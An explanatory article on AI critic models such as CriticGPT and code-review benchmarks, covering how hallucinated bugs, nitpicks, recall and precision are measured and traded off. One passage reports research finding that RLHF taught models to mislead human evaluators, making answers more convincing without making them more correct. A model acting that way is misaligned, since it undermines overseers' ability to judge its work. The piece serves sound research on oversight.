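# Hallucinated flaws and detected bugs: the precision-recall trade-off in AI critics

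## What an AI critic does and how its errors are counted

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, usually a program or an answer written by another language model, and lists what is wrong with it. Each claimed problem is called a finding. Critics review code changes, check the references in scientific papers, and help the people whose ratings are used to train chatbots. Critics can miss real problems or report problems that do not exist, and the easiest ways to reduce misses increase false reports.

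OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) contains a program short enough to serve as an example. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file lies inside the directory /safedir. Condensed, ChatGPT's answer was this:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
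    return open(full)
```

The `startswith` test compares text, not locations. A file at /safedir_old/keys.txt is outside the permitted directory, but its path begins with the same eight characters, so the function opens it. Suppose a critic returns these findings:

- The `startswith` test is insecure, because a directory with a similar name gets past it.
- A caller can escape with the path /safedir/../etc/passwd, because nothing removes the two dots.
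- The function opens files for reading only, which is no use to a caller who wants to write.

The complaint about `startswith` is correct and comes from CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI trained in 2024. A rater who misses this flaw will reward a program that leaks files. The claim about the two dots is made up for illustration. It is false because `os.path.abspath` resolves the dots, so the path becomes /etc/passwd and the function refuses it. A finding that describes a problem the work does not have is called a hallucinated bug. A reader who believes it will mark down code for a fault it doesn't have, or "repair" a line that works. The task never mentioned writing, so the remark about reading and writing is a nitpick, a finding that is true but too minor to be worth the reader's time.

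These kinds of comment can overlap. CriticGPT also raised the read-only point, but added that it could create vulnerabilities. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in the caption that this critique overstates the severity of the lesser issues. A comment that exaggerates the consequences of a real but minor issue is partly a nitpick and partly an invention, and whoever grades the critique has to decide how to classify it. In the caption to another sample, a pair of encryption functions, the paper's writers warn that at least one of CriticGPT's comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify which one.

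### Why raters needed critics

Critics of this kind grew out of a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Their comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a request x. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which credits the framework to Christiano and colleagues (2017), writes the link between scores and preferences as

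P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. The wider the gap in scores, the surer the prediction that a person would choose the first answer. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Human judgement enters this process at the comparisons, and a mistake there passes into the reward model and from there into the language model.

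Those mistakes can become more common with training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF made a model's answers more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks, and from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering with a task-specific reward model.

Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which was to train a model to point out flaws and show its critiques to the rater. They trained their critic to imitate human-written critiques of summaries of short texts. Raters found about 50% more flaws when they were shown eight of the model's critiques. In summaries that a person had deliberately made misleading, raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and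 27% without them.

Saunders and colleagues also noted that too many invalid critiques would waste labellers' time. Their critique task forced the model to object to every answer, even a perfect one. They also trained it to judge whether an answer had any flaws and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. When the writers of the misleading summaries reviewed the labellers' critiques, they judged 71% valid in the assisted group and 73% in the unassisted group. The assisted group therefore found more flaws with almost no loss of accuracy. But labellers had chosen which of the model's critiques to adopt, so those percentages describe the person and the critic together, and the largest increase was in minor flaws.

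CriticGPT applied the idea to code and used RLHF to train the critic itself. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They compared this to precision and recall, two measures from research on search engines. Most later work on critics uses some version of the pair, though the calculations differ.

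### Counting by finding and counting by item

One method takes the finding as its unit. Someone draws up a list of the flaws in the work and matches the critic's findings against it:

precision = findings that match a real flaw ÷ all findings

recall = known flaws that some finding matches ÷ all known flaws

If the weak `startswith` test is the only flaw on the list for the /safedir program, the three-part critique above has a recall of 100%. Its precision depends on what counts as an error. It is one third if nitpicks count against the critique and two thirds if only false claims do.

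Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) count errors this way in *SWR-Bench*, which covers over 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Half contain problems that human reviewers raised at the time. The other half are clean, so any comment on those is false by definition. The tool and model with the best overall score, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 16.65% and a recall of 23.18%. It averaged 1.32 findings per pull request, of which 1.10 matched nothing on the list of known problems.

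Counting by finding leaves one quantity out of reach. There is no way to count the problems that a critic rightly did not claim, because the supply of possible false claims has no limit, and so no rate of false alarms per opportunity exists. The other method solves this by taking the whole item (an answer, a program, a reference) as the unit. A critic flags an item or passes it, and every item is either flawed or clean:

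recall = flawed items flagged ÷ all flawed items

clean-item flag rate = clean items flagged ÷ all clean items

precision = flawed items flagged ÷ all items flagged

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, applies this method to short Python functions and uses hidden tests to determine which are defective. A function counts as flagged when the critic rates at least one finding serious enough to block the code. The critic read each function eight times and flagged 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once.

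Item counts can credit a critic for the wrong reason. If a critic's whole output on the /safedir program were the false claim about the two dots, an item count would record a success, since the program is flawed and the critic flagged it. A finding count would record one hallucinated bug and one miss. Dong measured how much the two counts differ in two further studies. The critic flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results, but only 21 of those flags came with a sound finding about the fault. It also flagged 65 of 140 datasets with an injected fault, and 61 of those flags passed the same test. The gap was small in both studies, but Dong made both checks after the fact, and the gap may be larger elsewhere. Item counts also treat one false complaint about a clean program the same as ten, although the difference matters to the person who has to read them.

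The clean-item flag rate is usually called the false-positive rate, but that name can be confusing because authors define "positive" differently. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a positive is a program that meets its requirements, so a false positive is a bad program that the reviewer accepts, and a false negative is a good program that it rejects. Dong uses the two terms the opposite way.

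### Why longer lists raise both rates

If a critic assigns a confidence level to every problem it could report and reports only those above a threshold, lowering the threshold can add findings, real or false, but cannot remove any. Recall and the clean-item flag rate can therefore rise or stay the same, but not fall.

In a toy example, each finding has a 20% chance of naming a particular bug and a 30% chance of being false, independently of the other findings. A critique with four findings then has a 59% chance of catching the bug and a 76% chance of containing at least one false claim. If the critic lists the findings it is most confident in first, later findings will catch fewer bugs and be false more often than this example assumes.

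A longer list of findings does not by itself catch more bugs, though. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a plain prompt, and again with the output of static-analysis tools (programs that search code for suspicious patterns) added to it. Findings per pull request rose from 1.35 to 4.63, while recall fell from 14.31% to 11.23%. Adding the tool output produced a different and worse list rather than extending the original one.

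### One critic at two base rates

Precision by item depends on the share of items that are flawed, which is independent of the critic. Suppose a critic with a recall of 60% and a clean-item flag rate of 10% reviews 1,000 answers.

| | 200 of 1,000 flawed | 50 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged (60%) | 120 | 30 |
| Clean answers flagged (10%) | 80 | 95 |
| Precision by item | 60% | 24% |

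The critic is the same in both columns, but most of its flags are correct in the left column and three quarters are false in the right. The right column could show the same critic a year later, after the model that writes the answers has improved and the critic has not changed.

Odds make the dependence plain:

flawed : clean among flagged items = (recall ÷ clean-item flag rate) × (flawed : clean among all items)

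A flag from the critic multiplies the odds that an answer is flawed by 60 ÷ 10 = 6. Odds of 1 to 4 among all answers become 6 to 4 among the flagged ones, a precision of 60%, and odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, a precision of 24%. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* reports a larger drop for a simulated classifier, whose precision at the same setting falls from 0.87 when one case in ten is positive to 0.39 when one in a hundred is.

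Automated bibliography checks have this problem. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well language models tell real references from fabricated or garbled ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision. It caught 47.6% of the bad references and flagged 5.0% of the good ones. If 2% of the references in a batch of submissions are bad, which the researchers consider realistic, about 16% of its flags would be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the bad references but flagged 16.1% of the good ones, so by the formula above only about 10% of its flags would be right at the same rate. Which model is preferable depends on who has to check the flags and how much harm a missed fabrication does.

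The same arithmetic applies to precision figures from any benchmark. Zeng and colleagues made half of their pull requests clean, so their precision figures apply to that mix. The same tools' precision should be lower on a project where nine in ten changes are clean.

### Operating points and the Pareto frontier

An operating point is the recall and false-alarm rate that a critic has with a particular model, prompt and rule for what counts as a flag. One critic has many operating points, so its recall can't be stated without specifying the configuration. Dong graded a single set of readings by two rules. When only findings serious enough to block the code counted, one model flagged 3.6% of defective functions and 3.3% of correct ones, hardly better than chance. When any finding counted, in what Dong labels an exploratory analysis, the model's rates on the same readings were 59.1% and 34.0%.

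A critic's operating point also changes over time. Kim and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026, using a hosted service whose behaviour changed between the two runs. The share of good references the model flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%.

On a graph with the clean-item flag rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, an operating point below and to the right of another has lower recall and more false alarms, so nobody has a reason to choose it. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, where recall cannot rise without more false alarms. Among the models that Kim and colleagues tested without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 are both on the frontier, far apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 is well inside it, with slightly lower recall than Sonnet (91.1%) and a flag rate of 70.2%.

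A change improves a critic only if it pushes the precision-recall frontier outward, rather than trading precision for recall along the same frontier. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report both kinds of change for OpenAI's code reviewer. Varying the instructions from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible moved the reviewer along its frontier. A later model with access to the whole repository had both higher recall and higher precision.

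It is hard to tell from a single pair of figures whether a new critic is better at finding flaws or just flags more items. Suppose it catches 70% of flawed items where the old critic caught 60%, but flags 20% of clean items instead of 10%. Randomly flagging one in nine of the items the old critic passed would also raise the flag rate on clean items to 20%, and would raise recall to about 64%. A fair comparison loosens the old critic's settings until it flags 20% of clean items. If it then catches 70% of flawed items, the frontier between recall and false flags has not moved.

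## How detection and false alarms are measured

To compare two critics, researchers need an answer key that identifies the flawed programs in advance, and a person or another model to judge whether each finding is true. Researchers make these keys in different ways, and a critic's score can change more with the choice of key or judge than with the critic's own settings.

### Where the known flaws come from

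A reference bug is a flaw that researchers already know about and use to test a critic. McAleese and colleagues made most of theirs by what they call tampering. A contractor added a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor could run a critic on the edited program, and the researchers asked for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

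The researchers planted bugs because critiques of ordinary answers are hard to compare. Raters may be unable to check an obscure claim, and they may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Many ordinary answers also have no serious bug. With a planted bug, the rater knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

The one-in-three rule is a weak filter. If a critic catches a given bug with probability p on each independent attempt, it catches the bug on all three with probability p³, so the bug qualifies with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time qualifies in 87.5% of cases, and one that it catches 80% of the time qualifies in 49%. The rule mostly removes bugs that the critic hardly ever misses, and McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce it. They still found that collecting bugs against a critic made the bugs noticeably harder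 to find, for other critics and for the research team.

Recall on tampered programs therefore depends partly on which critic the contractors used. They used ChatGPT for much of the data and an early CriticGPT for another large part. When bugs are selected partly because a critic missed them, that critic will score lower on them than an equally good critic that wasn't used to select them.

Planting bugs by hand could also make the edited lines look different from those around them, and a critic might then learn to spot the edit without understanding the bug. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell edited programs from unedited ones. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. A different bias remains, because contractors insert the kinds of bug that occur to them. CriticGPT learned mainly from these bugs and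 came to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them.

McAleese and colleagues also tested their critics on naturally occurring bugs, taken from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Because a person had already caught every one of these bugs, the set is easier than it should be. Contractors' critiques of these programs were more often comprehensive than their critiques of programs with planted bugs, and the planted bugs were more severe on average. Neither set includes the natural bugs that raters overlooked, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for finding.

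Hidden tests can find some faults that no one has noticed. A program has a fault if it passes the tests its author could see but fails others that the researchers held back. But a failed test shows only that the program is wrong for some input, and doesn't provide a description of the fault to compare with a critic's findings.

McAleese and colleagues used hidden tests in a side experiment with an early critic. They sampled ChatGPT many times on hard contest problems until they had both a passing and a failing solution to each, then asked contractors to pick the passing one within 20 minutes without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy. The researchers suspect this was because they sampled many times to find each solution but made only one attempt at each critique. Their choice of problems may also have contributed, since problems hard enough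 to puzzle the contractors are likely to be hard for the critic too.

### CriticGPT's rating form

Once there was a program with a known bug, contractors rated critiques of it. Each contractor saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without being told who or what had written them, and scored each one from 1 to 7 on these questions:

| Question | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the reference bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
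| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it, relative to the others? | the worst | the best |

The form used the term "fake problem" for a hallucinated bug. On every question but the last, a 4 meant that the contractor was unsure. Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and a more experienced reviewer checked a sample of the work.

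The researchers did not treat a 5 from one contractor as equal to a 5 from another. People rate more consistently within a set of four than across sets, so the analysis used only the comparisons. If critique A scored 1 for comprehensiveness and critique B scored 2, then B had won that comparison, and a tie counted as half a win for each. From these results the researchers fitted Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess. If two critics have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a contractor prefers A's critique is

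P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

When two critics have equal Elo scores, each is expected to be preferred in 50% of comparisons, and a critic with a 100-point lead is expected to be preferred in 64%. On the naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 91 points. Elo scores are relative, so a critic can have the best score on the fake-problem question and still invent bugs in most of its critiques if its rivals do so more often.

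Like item counts, the two "at least one" questions ignore how many false claims or nitpicks a critique contains. A contractor who is certain that a critique contains a fake problem gives it a 7, whether one of its five findings is fake or all five are. The conciseness and overall ratings may distinguish these cases, but they also reflect other qualities.

This way of counting can rank a less precise critic above a more precise one. Suppose one critic writes eight findings per critique, of which 10% are false, and another writes two, of which 30% are false. If false findings occur independently, 57% of the first critic's critiques contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁸), against 51% of the second's (1 − 0.7²). The first critic scores slightly worse by this count, even though 90% of its findings are true, against 70% of the second's. That ranking is defensible if a single false claim is enough to mislead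 a rater. It is misleading if the main harm is the time spent checking claims, because each of the first critic's critiques gives the reader, on average, about seven true findings and less than one false one.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other significantly more on whether a critique included the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The likely reason is that contractors had a description of the reference bug and only had to look for it in the critique. To rule out a fake problem, they had to check every claim against the code, and to identify a nitpick they had to decide how much a true claim mattered. Contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the program was an ordinary low-rated answer, but agreed more when it had a planted bug with a description.

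The study therefore measures recall more reliably than precision. Random disagreement between contractors pushes the result of a comparison towards 50%, so a real difference in how often two critics invent bugs can look smaller than it is. But the recall measure covers only bugs that somebody had already described. The question about other severe problems was meant to cover the rest, but it is one of the questions on which contractors agreed less.

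Familiarity with the bugs also biased the ratings. During training data collection, contractors rated three model-written critiques and one assembled from their own descriptions of the bugs they had planted. They scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did. For the evaluation, the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own work.

### True findings that are not on the list

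CriticGPT's raters judged the claims in each critique, so a critic wasn't penalised for reporting a real bug that nobody had planted, as long as the rater recognised it as real. This takes skilled raters a lot of time. Code-review benchmarks usually match findings against a fixed list automatically and count everything unmatched as a false alarm.

Counting every finding that isn't on the list of known problems as a false alarm understates precision when the list is incomplete. For example, a critic might report ten findings, of which two match the list, four are real problems missing from it, and four are false. Its measured precision is 20%, but its true precision is 60%. If a better critic finds two more unlisted problems and nothing else changes, its measured precision drops to 17% while its true precision rises to 67%.

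Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, illustrate how incomplete such lists are. They extracted 391 confirmed issues from the original reviewers' and developers' discussions of 200 pull requests, which came from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages. They then had six language models review the same changes, and gave 2,145 of the resulting comments to a team of 80 software engineers. At least two engineers independently checked each comment, and a core group of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 comments to the list, for a total of 1,505. A critic that reported exactly those 1,505 issues would have had a precision of 26% against the original list, even though engineers had confirmed every one.

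Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the longer list is also incomplete. Each of 1,027 issues was found by only one of the six models, and only 11 issues were found by three. With so little overlap, a seventh model would probably add many more. The models overlapped even less with people, since the published counts imply that they raised only 31 of the 391 issues from the human discussions.

Building the list from model output also favours the models that helped to build it. Five of the six were later tested on it, and each had contributed issues that the others had missed. An equally capable model that had not contributed would be at a disadvantage in both recall and precision. Precision was still low. GPT-5.2, given the changed lines and the pull request's title and description, matched 47.1% of the list with a precision of 7.0%. Some of the other 93% of its findings must be real, but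 finding out how many would require checking them.

The list also includes issues that some teams might consider nitpicks. Zhang and colleagues classify 626 of the 1,505 issues, or 42%, as concerning maintainability and readability. One example is a suggestion to replace a direct logging call that might produce unwanted output in production. Raising such points improves a critic's precision and recall on this benchmark, but a team that considers them nitpicks would score the same output lower.

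Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, took the opposite approach and kept the list strictly human. The references are comments that engineers wrote while reviewing 350 pull requests, and Kumar excluded any pull request where more than 30% of the comments appeared to come from AI tools. To avoid punishing critics for the gaps, Kumar had a judge model sort findings into three groups:

- "Confirmed" findings raise the same issue as a human comment.
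- "Plausible" findings are correct about the visible code, but no reviewer had raised them.
- "Fabricated" findings are factually wrong or refer to code that the critic had not been shown.

Only the last group counts as hallucination. In a trial of eight models on 100 of the pull requests, the models detected between 21% and 31% of the issues that humans had raised when given little more than the changed lines. The share of findings that were fabricated, averaged over three amounts of context, ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B.

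These fabrication rates are closer to what a reader would call false alarms than AACR-Bench's unmatched findings are. But they rely on the judge's ability to tell plausible claims from wrong ones by reading, without running the code. The evidence that the judge is reliable is modest. A blind relabelling of 30 of its verdicts gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A second judge model agreed with the first on 78.7% of 127 comments, a kappa of 0.62. Under the definition of "fabricated", a critic can also be marked down for correctly inferring a problem in a file it has not seen.

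### Detection and usefulness as separate scores

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses one known defect per pull request instead of trying to list everything wrong with the change, and scores the remaining comments separately. The defects come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues paired with the code changes that fixed them. The researchers started with 500 human-validated issues and kept those where Claude Opus 4.5 judged that closer review might have prevented the defect. They then searched each project's version history for the earlier pull request that had introduced the faulty lines, and kept the case only if there was exactly one. This left 174 issues.

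Defects of this kind have the opposite bias to those ChatGPT's raters caught, because each one got past whatever review took place and someone reported it later. The sample is also narrow, since 63 of the 174 cases come from one project, Django. The issues and fixes are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data, which would inflate its detection rate.

A judge model reads every comment and labels it a hit on the known defect, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. The two scores are then

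known-defect detection rate = pull requests with at least one hit ÷ all pull requests

usefulness rate = (hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments

The best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, detected 33.7% and 33.0% of the known defects in a set-up where the model revises its own review. The detection rate also depends on the mix of defects in the set, since GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones in the same set-up.

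Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but detected only 8.1% of the defects. The usefulness rate alone would mislead a buyer about how many bugs the tool catches. It also doesn't measure precision in bug-finding, because remarks about style count as valid suggestions. A tool that made only correct but trivial remarks could have a usefulness rate near 100%. The judges are also instructed to label comments as noise only if they seem really annoying or unhelpful and to treat the rest as valid, which tends to raise the rate.

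Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same fixed set of comments. These are the results for two of the systems, each reviewing the code in a single pass:

| Judge | GPT-5.2: detection | GPT-5.2: usefulness | GPT-5-mini: detection | GPT-5-mini: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 99.1% | 25.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4% | 81.7% | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.3% | 77.8% | 23.0% | 36.6% |

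All three judges put GPT-5.2 ahead on both measures, but they agree far less on the rates themselves. GPT-5-mini's detection rate varies by less than 5 points between judges, while its usefulness rate varies by 59 points, with one judge rating nearly all of its comments useful and another rating most of them not useful. Of the three judges, GPT-5.4 gave all nine systems in the study their highest usefulness rates and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave them their lowest. The 78.0% for Gemini Code Assist is an average over the three judges, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Like CriticGPT's contractors, the judges mostly agree on whether a comment describes a known bug but agree much less on the value of everything else.

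Human experts often disagree about how to label a critic's comments. Two software engineers and a technical director independently labelled 60 comments, all from GPT-5.2, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. One comment warned that certain syntax in a Django change would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7. It was labelled as noise, although the statement about Python is correct and its value depends on whether the project still supported those versions.

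Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of the experts on 71.7% of the comments, so it was about as good a judge as another expert. When it disagreed with them, it mostly labelled as a valid suggestion what they considered a hit. Such errors lower the detection rate but leave the usefulness rate unchanged, which is consistent with Claude giving eight of the nine systems their lowest detection rate. Pereira and colleagues conclude that comparisons under one judge are more reliable than absolute scores. The human check covered only one judge and one system, so it offers little help in deciding which judge's absolute scores are right.

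### Programs judged by hidden tests

In a preprint published in November 2026, Dong, an independent researcher, based the central measurement on tests rather than opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two rounds of solutions to 540 short Python problems from two public benchmarks. It saw each problem's description and some of its tests, but not the rest. Dong discarded every program that failed a visible test, then classed the remaining programs as correct if they passed the hidden tests and defective if they failed them. This left 110 defective programs, from 56 problems, and 910 correct ones, of which Dong drew 150 at random. The critic, usually a model from a different company, saw the description, the visible tests and the program.

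The 30.0% recall over eight readings covers only the defective solutions that remained after the visible tests had caught the easier bugs. About nine in ten of the solutions had either no detectable fault or an obvious one. Recall over all the bugs the model wrote could be quite different.

An AI agent, Claude, designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the study's experiments under Dong's direction. GPT-6 Astra, a model from another company, reviewed the reports, although it was also one of the critics under test. Dong registered the hypotheses and stopping rules before nearly all of the work. No human rated anything. The counts based on executed tests are less open to bias from this arrangement than the classifications that models made afterwards.

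Dong found that items the answer key labels clean may contain errors. In a study of scientific results, the critic read reports that came with the program, its inputs and a log of the run, and flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be in order. A check of each flag showed that eight were correct. Some of those reports, for example, made a false statement about where the inputs came from or gave a unit that contradicted the documentation. The other four flags rested on faulty calculations or a nonexistent syntax error. Removing the eight faulty reports from the clean group reduces the flag rate from 16% to 6%. Dong's study of scientific datasets had a similar problem, with a description card and its data file using different names for one column.

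Reading the flags can also confirm that a critic is wrong. On the datasets, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of 140 clean items, and at least 48 of those flags included a claim, such as a wrong row count or a missing column, that the file contradicts.

Labels based on hidden tests can also be wrong, because passing a test suite doesn't prove a program correct. Dong took 20 of the flagged programs from the "correct" group in the main study and tried the inputs mentioned in the critic's findings. Two programs' results disagreed with the benchmark's reference solution, so the critic may have found faults that the hidden tests missed. Nine programs agreed with the reference on every input, and the findings on the other nine contained no input that could be tried.

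Dong's other finding concerns bugs that the critic missed. A critic can miss a bug because the task description is ambiguous. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list, and the list is 5, 5, 3. Both 5 and 3 fit the description. If the hidden test accepts only 3, a program that returns 5 is defective by that test, and a critic that accepts the program has missed a bug, even though the description doesn't show which answer the test's author had in mind.

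Cases like this seem to be common among the misses. Critics from three model families read each program a combined twenty times and failed to flag 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models then judged whether the description determined the value that the hidden test expected, and both answered no for 44 of the 57. If both are right, some of the apparently poor recall is due to the benchmark, and improving the critic could not be expected to remove it.

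The evidence for this is weaker than the test results. Two raters classified the programs after the fact, one of them was the agent that had run the study, and their classification reversed an earlier one of the same programs. Some outside support comes from other researchers, who had separately listed twelve problems in one of the benchmarks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of the twelve appear among Dong's defective programs, and the raters had put nine of them in the unsettled group.

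An unsettled description doesn't guarantee a miss, either. The two raters put 68 of the 110 defective programs in that group. When Dong pooled forty readings from six model families, 43 of the 68 (63%) received a flag from at least one reading, as did 35 of the other 42 (83%). Some of those flags may have been for the wrong reason. To test the explanation directly, Dong tried to build a set of problems whose descriptions settled every tested value, but the attempt failed.

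## How CriticGPT set the trade-off by training and search

CriticGPT's developers had two ways to influence how many real and false problems it reported. Training on human ratings shaped the critiques it wrote by default. A search procedure then generated many critiques of each program and picked one. Changing a single number in the selection rule made the chosen critique longer or shorter.

The results date from 2024 and concern GPT-4-class models that reviewed short Python answers. Answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens (words or parts of words), and the critic saw one block of code with no access to other files. OpenAI was starting to bring similar models into its labelling pipeline when it announced CriticGPT in June 2024. In a December 2025 post, Maja Trębacz and colleagues wrote that earlier research such as CriticGPT "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable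 for deployment in practice". Trębacz, the lead author, had devised CriticGPT's search procedure.

### Training on ranked critiques

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model. McAleese and colleagues kept the rest of CriticGPT's training close to ChatGPT's, so that they could see how much training specifically for critique would add. It had four steps:

1. Models wrote several critiques of each answer.
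2. Contractors rated the critiques on the form described earlier, which included an overall score relative to the other critiques.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. The critic wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the critic in small steps so that high-scoring critiques became more likely.

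Collecting the ratings took several months and involved many successive critics of different sizes. The published token counts imply a training set of about 13,000 answers and 45,000 model-written critiques. The reward model also learned from as many comparisons of ordinary ChatGPT answers as the computing budget allowed.

The reward model learned only from the overall rankings, not from contractors' separate scores for fake problems and nitpicks. Those faults affected the critic only to the extent that they lowered a critique's rank. McAleese and colleagues describe a choice between two critiques of a buggy program. One correctly identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. The more often contractors rank the first critique higher, the smaller the penalty the reward model learns for a false claim that accompanies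 a real bug.

The instructions asked contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. These goals conflict, so the trained critic's operating point depended on how contractors weighed them when ranking critiques, not on a number that anyone set. Changing it by training alone would require new rankings, or a different way of using the old ones, and another round of optimisation.

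### Critics trained without planted bugs

Most of the training data came from programs in which contractors had planted bugs. The researchers also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, and these critics did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs.

The evidence for this comes from automated evaluation, in which GPT-4 answered the questions that contractors would normally answer. The results were poor enough that the researchers didn't present human ratings of these critics. They gave no figures for the size of the gap and limited the claim to their own computing budget.

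They suspect the cause was lower agreement between contractors who had no known bug to look for, since a reward model trained on inconsistent rankings gives the critic a poor target. The experiment can't separate this from another explanation, that many ordinary answers have no serious bug, so a critic trained on them would less often earn a reward for finding one. A test could describe to contractors a known bug in each unmodified program, which would raise agreement without planting bugs.

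Researchers have since developed other ways to make the training signal more reliable. *ExecuCritic* (2026), for instance, ties a code critic's rewards to what happens when the program runs, which requires an executable test for every training task.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

The search procedure is called Force Sampling Beam Search. A beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most promising. "Force" means that this version makes the critic raise another point when it might otherwise have stopped.

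CriticGPT's format made the search procedure possible. Each finding starts with a quotation from the program, which the researchers call a highlight, and then comments on the quoted lines. The quotation opens with three backticks, so if the procedure adds three backticks to the end of an unfinished critique, the model continues by quoting part of the program and commenting on it.

The search then works as follows:

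1. Start with an empty critique and add the opening backticks. Have the critic write four continuations.
2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the marker that ends each of the two critiques, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Add the opening backticks again, and have the critic write four continuations of each.
4. Score the new critiques, keep the best two, and continue in the same way until there have been four rounds of writing.
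5. Gather the critiques from all four rounds and choose the one with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's score for the whole critique. The length modifier is a number that the researchers set in advance.

For the /safedir program, one of the first four continuations might quote the `startswith` line, and another might quote the line that opens the file. If the reward model scores the first one highly, the next round adds more comments to it. CriticGPT's published critique of this program ends with a general remark that the issues need attention. The third step removes such closing remarks because a new finding would read oddly after them.

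The first round produces four critiques from a single starting point. Each of the next three rounds produces four critiques from each of two survivors, or eight per round. The total is

4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

The search makes its final choice from all 28 critiques, including those it dropped along the way, so it can return a short critique from the first round even after generating much longer ones.

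The search applies the length modifier only at the last step. In earlier rounds it selects which critiques to extend by reward model score alone, so it may drop a critique that identifies a real bug but also includes a badly worded comment before the length modifier can raise its score. The critic may or may not find the same bug again in a later continuation.

### How the length modifier chooses a critique

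Suppose a search leaves three critiques with 2, 4 and 6 highlights, and the reward model scores them 1.8, 1.2 and 0.1. These scores are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a long critique has more room for nitpicks and false claims, which lower its score. The table shows each critique's total at three settings of the modifier.

| Highlights | Reward score | Total at 0 | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
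|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | **1.8** | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.8** | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | **3.7** |

A modifier of 0 selects the shortest critique, 0.4 the middle one and 0.6 the longest. Going from two highlights to four lowers the reward by 0.6, or 0.3 per highlight, so the middle critique scores higher than the shortest once the modifier exceeds 0.3. Going from four to six lowers the reward by 1.1, or 0.55 per highlight, so the longest critique scores highest once the modifier exceeds 0.55. The modifier is in effect the largest loss of reward the search allows for one more highlight.

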